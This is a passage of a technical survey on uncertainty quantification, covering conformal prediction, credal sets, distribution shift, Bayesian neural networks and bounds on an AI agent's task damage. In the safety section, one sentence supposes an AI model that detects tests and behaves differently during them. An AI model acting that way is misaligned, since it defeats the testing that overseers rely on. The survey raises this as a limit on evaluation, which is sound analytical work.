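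Cabezas and colleagues tested EPICSCORE on 13 data sets at the 90 per cent level, with 50 random splits of each. They used the interval score, for which lower is better. The score is the interval's length plus, if the outcome falls outside the interval, 20 times its distance from the nearest endpoint. The best version of EPICSCORE used a neural network with dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random to imitate draws from a posterior. This version had the lowest score, or one statistically close to the lowest, on 12 of the 13 data sets.

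On house prices, its score was 27 per cent lower than with plain residuals, but most of this gain came from adapting to noise. Across the 13 data sets, the network version was between 1 per cent worse and 6 per cent better than the best of the three residual-based baselines, two of which adapt to noise. A random split puts few test cases in sparse regions, so these averages are only weak evidence of how well the method handles missing knowledge.

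Cabezas and colleagues examined unusual cases more directly in an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, with a nominal coverage level of 80 per cent. When they grouped the prediction sets by size, the lowest coverage in any group was 73 per cent for EPICSCORE and 55 per cent for adaptive prediction sets. EPICSCORE also gave larger sets for the 150 images least like the others.

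### Conformalised credal sets

The position of a credal set (here, a collection of candidate label distributions for a case) shows how noisy the labels are, and its size shows how much is unknown. In the drug example, a credal set for the success rate running from 48 to 52 per cent would mean that the outcome is close to a coin toss, while one running from 5 to 95 per cent would mean that the rate itself is unknown.

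Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, build such sets by treating the whole label distribution as the outcome. Each training and calibration case therefore needs a distribution as its label, such as the share of 100 annotators who chose each answer. One version trains a classifier and uses the distance between the predicted and true distributions as the score. Another predicts a Dirichlet distribution over label distributions and gives high scores to those improbable under it.

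The credal set contains every distribution whose score is below the conformal threshold. The usual marginal guarantee then applies to the true label distribution, which is stronger than a guarantee of covering a single label.

The choice of score affects whether the set's size can vary between cases. With total variation distance and two labels, the set is the predicted probability plus or minus a fixed amount, cut off at 0 and 1. Apart from this cutoff, it has the same size for familiar and unfamiliar cases, like an interval from plain residuals. The Dirichlet version can give larger sets to cases where its predicted distribution is more spread out.

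Javanmardi and colleagues tested five scores on 3,113 pairs of English sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers used 500 pairs for calibration, and average coverage over ten random splits matched or exceeded the nominal level.

Even 100 annotators give only an estimate of the true shares, with a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the guarantee applies to the observed shares. Javanmardi and colleagues can extend it to the true shares only with a known bound on how much sampling error can change the score. In simulations, the sets nearly always reached the nominal coverage of the true distribution, even with one label per case, but the thresholds were larger with fewer labels. A large credal set can therefore result from noisy labels as well as from a lack of knowledge about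 the case.

The method is also hard to use with many classes, because the sets have no simple formula. With three classes, Javanmardi and colleagues checked a grid of 19,969 distributions. Two later papers extend the use of credal sets. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives a small set of labels from a credal set, and *CREDO* (2026) applies conformal calibration to credal sets for numerical outcomes.

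### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Statisticians disagree about how much of the straight line's error on the parabola counts as aleatoric. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes two schools of thought, using a similar example. One counts all of the error as aleatoric, because no amount of data removes it while the analyst keeps the straight line. The other counts only the noise of 0.1, because fitting a curve would remove the rest.

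Epistemic uncertainty has conflicting definitions too. Suppose a drug either always works or never works, and both are equally plausible. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the highest possible value, but if epistemic uncertainty means the range of models still possible, it is close to its minimum because only two remain. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) similarly argues that mutual information measures disagreement between models more than ignorance.

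The boundary also depends on what the analyst records. Suppose half of the patients have a minor operation and stay three days on average, and the other half have a major one and stay seven, with a noise variance of 1 in both groups. If the records omit the type of operation, the noise variance appears to be 5, and a model fitted to them would class all of it as irreducible. Recording the type of operation reduces the variance to 1. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about measuring extra features, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) concludes that for many sources of uncertainty the split depends on the chosen class of models.

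Experiments give a separate reason for doubt. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) evaluated a wide range of estimators on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found none that properly separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates. The aleatoric estimates also detected unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic ones. These results count against existing estimators but do not prove that separation is impossible, since errors in approximating the posterior could affect both estimates.

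Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a proof that does not depend on such errors. Suppose a drug helps half of adults, all the data come from adults, and the question is whether it will help a child. It helps either 10 or 90 per cent of children, and the adult data don't show which. The mutual information is 0.53 bits whether the data cover ten adults or a million, but one child's result would reduce it to 0.21 bits. This uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure, but not by the common definition, which counts only uncertainty that more training data would remove.

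Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would reduce and a part that only a different source of data would reduce. Defenders of the usual definition can answer that "reducible" always meant reducible by any kind of data. Young accepts this reading, but points out that many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. The proof shows that users cannot determine from the epistemic term which data to collect, but it leaves the decomposition intact for a given model.

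Young also shows that the members of an ensemble can agree even when they lack knowledge. In a simulation of this example, eight networks learned to predict 50 per cent, which is the correct average when nobody knows the children's rate. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits, although the true epistemic term was 0.53 bits throughout. The predictions were well calibrated, so a calibration check could not have revealed the failure.

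*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes starting from the decision instead. It defines uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the action that seems best. This is the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss. The reducible part is how much that expected loss would fall after a stated plan of data collection. In the laboratory, a tenth reading would reduce the predictive variance from 1.1 to 1.091, so it has little value for prediction.

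That calculation still relies on the model. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) addresses this with a bias term, which compares the predictions with an external standard. Estimating the bias requires real outcomes, and Jiménez and colleagues recommend using held-out cases or expert knowledge. They also advise treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty.

### More data, abstention or acceptance

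The source of the uncertainty may not matter for a single decision. A doctor deciding today whether to rely on a prediction needs the total uncertainty, because an outcome with near-even odds is equally hard to act on whatever the reason. Separating lack of knowledge from noise matters when deciding whether to spend money on reducing the uncertainty.

*DEUP* (2021), short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains a second model to predict the first model's errors on held-out cases. It then subtracts a separate estimate of the noise from the predicted error and treats the remainder, which includes bias, as epistemic uncertainty. A laboratory can estimate the noise by repeating a measurement at the same input, but this isn't possible when the input is, for example, a patient's hospital stay.

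| Approach | Gather more data? | Abstain on this case? | Accept the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance or entropy decomposition | Yes if the epistemic term is large, but it does not identify which data | If the total is too large, provided the model is sound | Only after checking the model for bias |
| Conformal set from plain residuals | No information | No help with numerical outcomes, since every interval has the same width | No information |
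| EPICSCORE | A wide set where cases are few is a reason to | If the set is too wide to act on | Cannot tell, because the width combines both kinds |
| Conformalised credal set | Yes if the set is large and the labels are reliable | If the set is large or includes near-even probabilities | Yes if the set is small |
| Held-out errors compared with known noise | Yes, or improve the model, if the errors exceed the noise | If the predicted error is too large | Yes if the errors match the noise |

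These approaches lead to different decisions about the parabola at x = 1. The variance decomposition gives an epistemic term of zero, so an analyst who trusts it will accept a noise level of 0.31. With enough calibration cases and a good model of the scores, EPICSCORE would widen the interval to about 1/3 ± 0.79, which covers 90 per cent of the outcomes there. But repeated measurements at x = 1 would show that the noise is only 0.1, so a curved model could reach the same coverage with ± 0.16.

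## When new cases differ from past ones

Conformal prediction assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, and that assumption can be wrong, just as a likelihood or a prior can. It fails, for example, if a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and then admits sicker ones or changes its treatments.

Distribution shift occurs when new cases come from a different distribution than the past data. It can take two basic forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome at each input stays the same. For example, the hospital admits more elderly patients, who stay as long as elderly patients always have. In the other form, the distribution of the outcome at a given input changes, as when a new discharge policy shortens everyone's stay. The hospital can detect covariate shift from new patients' admission records, but it needs to know how long they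 stayed to detect the policy's effect.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Suppose a model's errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of one day for younger patients and two days for older ones. Last year a fifth of the patients were older, and a 90 per cent conformal interval calibrated on a large number of that year's cases was the prediction ± 2.0 days. It covered 95 per cent of younger patients and 68 per cent of older ones. If half of this year's patients are older, the same interval covers only 82 per cent of them all.

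Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such a change with the density ratio w(x), the probability density of input x among new cases divided by its density among past cases. In the example, w is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger ones, so each older patient counts four times as much. For a new case with input x, calibration case i gets the weight

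pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an extra score, set to infinity. The threshold is the smallest value such that the scores at or below it have total weight at least 1 − α. If w is the same for every input, each weight is 1/(n + 1) and the result is ordinary split conformal prediction.

The proof adapts the rank argument, in which all n + 1 cases were equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ), because its input is w(xᵢ) times as common among new cases as among past ones. The distribution of the outcome given the input is the same for past and new cases, so it cancels. The weighted threshold therefore gives marginal coverage of at least 1 − α over the new mix of patients.

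In the earlier example with nine calibration patients, the two largest residuals were 1.8 and 3.0 days, and the unweighted threshold at α = 0.2 was 1.8. Suppose these two patients were older and the other seven younger, with a weight of 4 for each older patient and 1 for each younger patient. For a new younger patient, the weights total 16, including the new patient's own. Residuals up to 1.8 account for 11 of the 16, which is less than the required 80 per cent, so the threshold rises to 3.0. For a new older patient, the weights total 19, and all nine residuals account for 15 of them, or 79 per cent, so the interval is infinite.

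With many calibration cases, the weighted 90 per cent interval for this year's patients is the prediction ± 2.62 days. It covers 99 per cent of younger patients and 81 per cent of older ones. Weighting restores average coverage to 90 per cent but does not equalise it across groups.

Unequal weights also make the threshold noisier. If 20 of 100 calibration patients are older and each gets four times the weight of the others, the effective sample size falls from 100 to 64.

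The density ratio is rarely known. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from past ones. If the classifier gives input x a probability p̂ of being new, the estimated ratio is p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant that cancels from the weights. This method needs many new inputs but not their outcomes.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils, with five inputs such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 random splits, they created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases with probabilities that depended on two of the inputs. Ordinary 90 per cent intervals covered 90.2 per cent of test cases on average without the shift and 82.2 per cent with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8 per cent, and weighting by a ratio estimated with either logistic regression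 or a random forest raised it to 91.0 per cent.

This was a favourable test, because there were only five inputs and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes gave a case a probability of exactly 1 of being new, which makes the ratio infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99. With hundreds of inputs, the ratio is much harder to estimate. No weighting works for input values that never occurred in past cases, such as the ages of children at a hospital that has treated only adults.

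Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same strategy for label shift, in which outcome frequencies change but the inputs that go with each outcome do not. For example, a disease may become rarer while its symptoms stay the same. The weights then depend on the ratio of each outcome's new frequency to its old one.

### How much coverage an unknown change can cost

If nobody knows how the distribution has changed, the hospital cannot compute the right weights, but it can still ask how bad the loss might be. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound that makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the cases. It uses the total variation distance, written d below, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. (This is half the variation distance in the Diaconis–Freedman bound.)

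The user first gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, according to how similar its distribution probably is to the new case's. The new case has weight 1. Dividing every weight by their total gives the normalised weights w̃ᵢ, and the threshold is the weighted one described above. Let R be the ordered list of all n + 1 scores, and let Rⁱ be the list that results from first swapping case i with the new case. Then

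coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ d(R, Rⁱ)

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds for any weights fixed in advance. The density-ratio method, by contrast, can lose its guarantee even with exchangeable data if the ratio is wrong.

If the cases are independent, d(R, Rⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the two cases' scores. If the model's errors before the new discharge policy were normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of one day, the interval of ± 1.64 days had 90 per cent coverage. The table compares the bound with the actual coverage after the policy shortens every stay, when all the calibration patients date from before it.

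| Reduction in stay | Coverage guaranteed by the bound | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 89.5 per cent | 89.8 per cent |
| 0.5 days | 79 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 1 day | 53 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 2 days | 9 per cent | 36 per cent |

The bound is informative for small changes and nearly useless for large ones. Measuring distances between scores instead of whole cases makes it much tighter. For a reduction of 0.1 days, the bound would allow a loss of 8 percentage points if computed from the distributions of the stays, but allows only half a point when computed from the absolute residuals. A change in an input that the model doesn't use may not affect the scores at all.

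Barber and colleagues suggest handling gradual drift with weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, this bound is two percentage points, regardless of the number of past cases. With equal weights and 1,000 past cases, the bound is ten points.

If a sudden change happened k cases ago, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300, so the weights give little protection immediately after the change. A smaller ρ adapts faster but reduces the effective number of cases and widens the intervals.

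The loss in the bound is added to α, so it matters more when the tolerable error rate is small. A loss of two percentage points raises an error rate of 10 per cent to 12 per cent, but raises one of 0.1 per cent to 2.1 per cent, 21 times as high.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. The model was a linear regression on prices and demand. As a control, they shuffled the same records, which makes them exchangeable. They also simulated a regression whose coefficients drift over 2,000 cases. They set the nominal level at 90 per cent and ρ at 0.99.

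| Method | Coverage, real order | Average width, real order | Coverage, shuffled | Coverage, simulated drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full conformal | 85.2 per cent | 0.565 | 89.9 per cent | 83.8 per cent |
| Weighted threshold | 89.0 per cent | 0.606 | 90.8 per cent | 88.8 per cent |
| Weighted threshold and weighted regression | 89.3 per cent | 0.527 | 90.8 per cent | 90.7 per cent |

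The shuffled column is strong evidence that the order of the records caused the undercoverage, since nothing else changed. Coverage averaged 85.2 per cent, but it was lower still during a long period in the middle of the record, when the transfers were noisier. In the last row, the regression itself also gives more weight to recent cases. This makes the predictions more accurate, so the intervals become narrower as well as more reliable. Barber and colleagues can let the fit depend on the order of the cases because they first swap the new case with a randomly chosen past one.

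In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed another approach, which adjusts the nominal coverage level after each new outcome, raising it if recent coverage has been too low and lowering it if recent coverage has been too high. This suits electricity forecasting, where outcomes arrive every half hour, better than medicine, where they may take years.

As Barber and colleagues point out, no method can guarantee coverage for a new distribution unrelated to the old one without further assumptions. Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, confirm in experiments that ordinary split conformal prediction loses marginal coverage in an unseen domain. They also prove that their own method is valid there, but any such proof has to assume something about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

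### Bayesian models under the same changes

If a Bayesian regression model is correct, its predictive intervals have nominal coverage at every input, averaged over the prior. They therefore keep that coverage when the distribution of inputs changes, and the analyst doesn't need a density ratio to correct for the change.

Suppose the outcome is a straight-line function of x plus normal noise with a known standard deviation of 1, and the analyst has 100 past cases with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. With a flat prior, the predictive variance at x is about

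1 + 1/100 + x²/33.3

At x = 3, far outside the past data, the 90 per cent interval has a half-width of 1.86, compared with 1.65 at the centre. Its coverage is still exactly 90 per cent. A conformal interval from plain residuals keeps a half-width of about 1.66 and covers 86 per cent of outcomes at x = 3. Weighting cannot help, because the density ratio is infinite there.

This advantage depends entirely on the straight line being right at x = 3, and data between −1 and 1 cannot confirm that. In the earlier example of a line fitted to a parabola, the 90 per cent Bayesian interval ran from −0.18 to 0.85 at every x and covered 91 per cent of outcomes. If new inputs fall only between 0.5 and 1, coverage drops to 84 per cent, even though these inputs all lie within the range of the past data. If they fall between 1 and 2, the interval misses nearly every outcome.

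A wrong model fails in this way because its pseudo-true parameter depends on the mix of inputs. The flat line is the best straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, but between 0.5 and 1 the best line rises steeply. It follows the parabola so closely there that a 90 per cent interval needs only ± 0.17. An analyst can move the fit towards this steeper line by weighting each past case's likelihood by w(x), as Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed. So a Bayesian with a wrong model needs the same density ratio as the conformal analyst. Applying the weights only to the conformal threshold restores 90 per cent coverage between 0.5 and 1, but with an interval of ± 0.58 around the flat line.

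A change in how outcomes depend on inputs harms both methods alike. A Bayesian who knew the old distribution of stays exactly would also report ± 1.64 days after the new discharge policy, and coverage would also be 36 per cent if stays became two days shorter. A model whose parameters drift over time can adapt, but it adds an assumption about the drift that may be wrong.

### Neural networks and approximate posteriors

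The posterior of a neural network covers thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can compute it exactly, so practitioners approximate it with methods such as dropout or an ensemble of separately trained networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the slope of the posterior to choose its steps, comes much closer to the exact posterior but takes far more computation. Since Bayesian averaging accounts for uncertainty about the weights, many researchers expected it to help with unfamiliar inputs.

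Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that a more faithful approximation of the Bayesian average often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. They compared it with a single network that uses only the most probable weights, which is close to standard training. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate. On heavily pixelated versions, it was 44 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the single network.

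Their explanation starts with the MNIST data set of handwritten digits, in which the corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. The weights that multiply these zeros have no effect on the network's predictions for the training images. The likelihood therefore carries no information about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each posterior draw gives them random values, while the single network uses their most probable value, which is zero. If noise later brightens the corners, the Bayesian average multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result to the next layer, but the noise has no effect on the single network.

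Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data. Noise often breaks this pattern, while rotating or shifting an image tends to preserve it. The Bayesian networks performed much better on rotated and shifted images than on noisy ones. Ensembles and dropout are largely unaffected because they stay close to the most probable weights. Bayesian linear regression is also mostly unaffected, because its average prediction equals the prediction from the most probable weights.

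The prior is at fault, because the model includes weights that handle the corrupted images well, such as those of the single network. More training images with black corners would not fix this. Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a prior that keeps the first-layer weights small in directions in which the training inputs do not vary. With this prior, the Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles on many corruptions, but they still did worse than the single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

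These 2021 experiments used small networks because the sampling took hours even on eight processors. They also measured accuracy rather than how often prediction sets contained the true label. A conformal set built on either kind of network would have no guarantee on pixelated images unless the calibration images were pixelated too.

A test can easily miss this problem even when it uses a benchmark for distribution shift, as a 2026 experiment by Wu and colleagues shows. They evaluated their threshold-selection method on one such benchmark, ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. The network had been trained on the ordinary ImageNet collection, so its image features were poorly suited to these photographs. But Wu and colleagues drew both the 2,000 calibration images and the 3,000 test images at random from ImageNet-A, which made them exchangeable. All four conformal methods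 had coverage between 78 and 80 per cent, at a nominal level of 80 per cent.

The result shows that recalibrating on labelled cases from the new setting works even if the underlying network fits poorly, but not that a threshold set before the shift would still work afterwards. The poor fit made the prediction sets large, averaging 40 labels for the best methods and about 123 for the others.

### A kidney-disease model in a second hospital

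In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease (CKD) from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. The study used 60 of these patients for conformal calibration, at a nominal level of 90 per cent, and 61 for testing. It then applied the same models and conformal thresholds to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

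| Classifier | Coverage, original data | Coverage, second cohort | Sets with exactly one label, second cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.803 | 0.237 | 100 per cent |
| Random forest | 0.967 | 0.206 | 80 per cent |
| Gradient boosting | 0.967 | 0.227 | 47 per cent |
| Support vector machine | 0.918 | 0.216 | 94 per cent |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.247 | 99 per cent |

Chance can explain the 0.803 for logistic regression on the original data, so it is not evidence that the guarantee failed there. With 60 calibration cases and 61 test cases, measured coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and 0.803 was the lowest of five results. The figures for the second cohort are far too low for chance to explain.

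The second cohort was a demonstration sample released for workshops and software testing. It was not meant to represent a clinical population, and Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not an external validation. Only 23.7 per cent of its patients had kidney disease, compared with 62.5 per cent in the original data. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. The outcome was also defined separately for the Boston patients, by a formula based mainly on creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

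The difference in prevalence cannot explain most of the lost coverage, although Eniolade names it as the most direct cause of the models' poor probability estimates. Suppose only the prevalence had changed and the random forest's 96.7 per cent coverage on the original data was accurate. Even if all its misses had been patients without the disease, coverage at the new prevalence would have been about 93 per cent. Most of the loss must therefore come from the missing inputs and other differences between the hospitals' records, so label-shift weights would not have corrected it.

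The logistic regression gave each of the 97 patients exactly one label and was right for 23, the same number who had the disease, so it probably labelled all 97 as having it. A doctor would have seen no warning in these sets, because a set with one label looks like a confident prediction. Gradient boosting, however, produced empty sets for 53 per cent of the second cohort, compared with 3 per cent of the original test patients. A hospital could notice such a change, and take it as a warning, before it knew any outcomes.

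Eniolade suggests using a fall in coverage as an alarm, but measuring coverage requires the true diagnoses. A hospital that has them can also recalibrate on its own patients. This would restore the marginal guarantee, but it would not make the models useful, because in Boston the models ranked patients about as well as chance. To reach 90 per cent coverage there, a model with no information about who is ill would have to give both labels to at least 58 per cent of patients.

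## Which failure is worse when an AI system must be shown to be safe

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent that carries out tasks on a company's computers. For each task, a prediction method gives an upper limit on the damage the agent could do, and the company blocks the task if the limit is too high. The dangerous error is a limit lower than the damage the agent actually does. A Bayesian limit can be too low because the model is wrong. Conformal prediction guarantees only an average error rate, so its errors can still occur on the most dangerous tasks.

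### The argument that a wrong model is worse

The argument against relying on a Bayesian limit has four premises:

1. A Bayesian safety claim is a probability calculated from a likelihood and a prior.
2. Nobody can write down the correct likelihood for an AI agent's behaviour in a large organisation.
3. If the likelihood is wrong, no known bound limits the gap between the stated probability of harm and its actual frequency.
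4. A conformal error rate has a known bound, which the developer can secure by drawing the calibration tasks at random from the tasks the agent will face.

Pinsker's inequality gives a bound for the third premise, but no realistic test could confirm that a model is accurate enough for the bound to be useful. The gap is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the true distribution and the model's. For this bound to guarantee a gap of 0.0001 or less, the divergence must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. Each case then adds no more than that, on average, to the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model, so 50 million cases give an average total of at most 1.

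The fourth premise holds for a fixed collection of tasks. If the agent is to process a million archived documents, staff can label a random sample and the guarantee applies to the rest. The premise is doubtful for next year's tasks, which nobody can sample today. If those tasks come from a different distribution, the bound on the loss of coverage again depends on the distance between the two distributions, which is unknown. Exchangeability between testing and use also fails if the model detects tests and behaves differently in them, however carefully the developer samples the tasks.

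### The argument that an average guarantee is worse

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. The conformal guarantee is an average over all tasks.
2. Serious harm is possible in only a small share of them.
3. Predictions are often least accurate for those tasks, because the training data contain few of them.
4. The company will read the guarantee as applying to the tasks it worries about.

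If 5 per cent of tasks are hazardous, a 90 per cent coverage guarantee can hold even if every hazardous task exceeds its limit. The limits need only hold for 94.7 per cent of the harmless tasks to give 90 per cent overall. Even a 95 per cent guarantee allows every hazardous task to exceed its limit. A test of average coverage would not detect these failures in either case.

The developer can avoid this by calibrating the hazardous tasks separately, if they can be identified beforehand. Nine hazardous cases are enough to give a finite 90 per cent limit, although the actual coverage is uncertain with so few. Relying on the average alone would require a 99.5 per cent level for all tasks, which needs at least 199 calibration cases and gives harmless tasks much higher limits. Neither remedy improves the predictions, and separate calibration does not help with a hazard that nobody has thought of.

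The third premise counts against Bayesian models too, since a wrong model can also have good average coverage and fail on the hazardous tasks. But a Bayesian limit comes with a probability for each task, so a high miss rate among the hazardous tasks contradicts the model, while it is compatible with the marginal conformal guarantee. The fourth premise describes a mistake by the reader, which the developer can prevent by reporting coverage for the hazardous tasks separately.

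### Very small error rates

A 90 per cent limit is far too weak for tasks that could destroy a company's records. If the tolerable error rate is 1 in 10,000 (α = 0.0001), a finite conformal threshold requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the largest score. The error rate then averages 0.0001 across calibration sets, but it exceeds 0.0002 for about 14 per cent of them. To be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is no more than 0.0001, the developer needs about 30,000 cases.

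A Bayesian model can give an estimate from far fewer cases because it assumes a shape for the tail of the distribution. If prediction errors are normal, the chance of an error larger than four standard deviations is 0.00006. If they follow a heavier-tailed Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance is 0.006, about a hundred times as high.

| Quantity | Normal errors | Student t errors, three degrees of freedom |
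|---|---|---|
| Coverage of ± 1.645 standard deviations | 90 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Chance of an error beyond four standard deviations | 0.00006 | 0.006 |
| Half-width needed for an error rate of 0.0001 | 3.9 standard deviations | 16.2 standard deviations |

If the true distribution is the Student t, the normal model's 90 per cent interval is slightly wider than necessary, but its 99.99 per cent interval is less than a quarter of the necessary width. Checking the model at the 90 per cent level would therefore give false reassurance about rare errors. A sample of 100 cases could also miss the problem, because more than half of such samples from the Student t distribution contain no error beyond four standard deviations.

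This mistake cannot happen with the conformal method. With 100 calibration cases at α = 0.0001, its limit is infinite, because those cases alone cannot support a claim about errors of 1 in 10,000. But if the company blocks every task with an infinite limit, it cannot use the agent at all. A developer who knows from the agent's design that damage cannot exceed a certain amount can give a useful limit without 9,999 cases, because the design provides information about the tail that the sample lacks.

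### How many cases reveal a failure

A developer can check either kind of limit by recording how often the actual damage exceeds it. A one-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate needs about 70 randomly chosen labelled cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in coverage from 90 to 80 per cent. If the same drop affects only hazardous tasks, and these are 5 per cent of the total, the developer needs about 1,400 random cases to get 70 hazardous ones.

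Larger failures are easier to detect. If the limits fail for every hazardous task, two labelled hazardous tasks are enough to reveal the problem, because the limits would fail on both only 1 per cent of the time if coverage were 90 per cent. A random sample of about 40 tasks contains two hazardous ones on average, but someone has to think of examining them as a separate group.

The normal model's hundredfold underestimate of the tail is also fairly easy to detect. If the prediction errors follow the Student t distribution and their standard deviation is known, 480 cases have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error beyond four standard deviations. Under the normal model, the chance is 3 per cent. Smaller discrepancies at very low error rates are much harder to detect. Telling an error rate of 0.0002 from one of 0.0001 takes about 80,000 labelled cases, by the same approximation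 that gives 70 cases in the first example.

These counts assume that someone can determine the actual damage soon after each task. If the damage takes a year to appear, the company may complete thousands of tasks before it notices either kind of failure. A drop in coverage from 90 to 80 per cent may be tolerable during that time, but a single disastrous task may not be.

### Acting on a probability or on a set

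Which error matters more also depends on how the company uses the prediction. With a calibrated probability for each outcome, it can choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good a result is. A prediction set doesn't give probabilities for individual outcomes, so the company needs a different rule for choosing an action.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study a decision-maker who wants a guaranteed level of utility with probability at least 1 − α. Their max–min rule chooses the action with the best worst-case result among the outcomes in the prediction set. If the decision-maker knows only that the sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, with α below one-half, this rule gives the best guarantee against the least favourable distribution.

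Kiyani and colleagues also prove that someone who knows the full distribution and wants the highest average guaranteed utility loses nothing by acting on a suitably designed set. For each case, the best set contains every outcome for which the action taken reaches a chosen level of utility, and it is generally not the smallest set possible. Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, estimates these sets from a model's probabilities and then adjusts one number to secure marginal coverage.

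In a test on chest X-rays, the possible conditions included normal lungs and COVID-19. These are the utilities for two of the four actions:

| True condition | No action | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 8 |

For a patient with a 70 per cent chance of being normal and a 30 per cent chance of having COVID-19, taking no action has an expected utility of 7.0 and testing has 5.2, so a decision-maker who maximises expected utility does nothing. If the prediction set contains both conditions, the lowest possible utility is 0 for no action and 4 for testing, so a decision-maker who uses the max–min rule tests the patient.

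Applying the expected-utility rule to calibrated probabilities led to no action in over 60 per cent of COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration at α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10 per cent and lowered average utility by less than 5 per cent. Kiyani and colleagues present the first result as a weakness of trusting the probabilities, but it also reflects the utility table. Under that table, doing nothing is better than testing until the probability of COVID-19 exceeds 43 per cent. If leaving a case untreated had a utility of −100 instead of 0, testing would be better from about 5 per cent.

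The max–min rule protects only against outcomes in the prediction set. Suppose letting the agent perform a task usually saves £100 but has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing £1 million of damage. The expected loss is about £900, so the company should block the task if it cares about expected cost. But a 99 per cent set can leave out the disaster, and the max–min rule would then allow the task. A Bayesian model that put the probability of disaster at 0.001 per cent would lead to the same mistake. Near the break-even probability of about 0.01 per cent, a small error in the estimated tail probability can change the decision.

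An average error rate may be sufficient for repeated decisions in which every miss does about the same harm. It is inadequate if the harm varies greatly, because the few misses it allows may cause most of the harm. The guarantee for Risk-Averse Calibration is also marginal, so it allows failures to concentrate among COVID-19 patients. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each true condition and each chosen action to future work.

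### False confidence in satellite safety

Satellite operators have long used a Bayesian probability of collision, which can mislead even when the likelihood is correct. Tracking data give an estimate of how far apart two objects will pass. Suppose the error in their estimated relative position is normal with standard deviation S in each direction of a plane, and the objects collide if the true distance between them is less than their combined radius R. With a flat prior on the relative position, the probability of collision is the posterior probability that this distance is less than R.

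This probability is highest when the estimate itself is a direct hit, and it then equals

1 − exp(−R²/(2S²))

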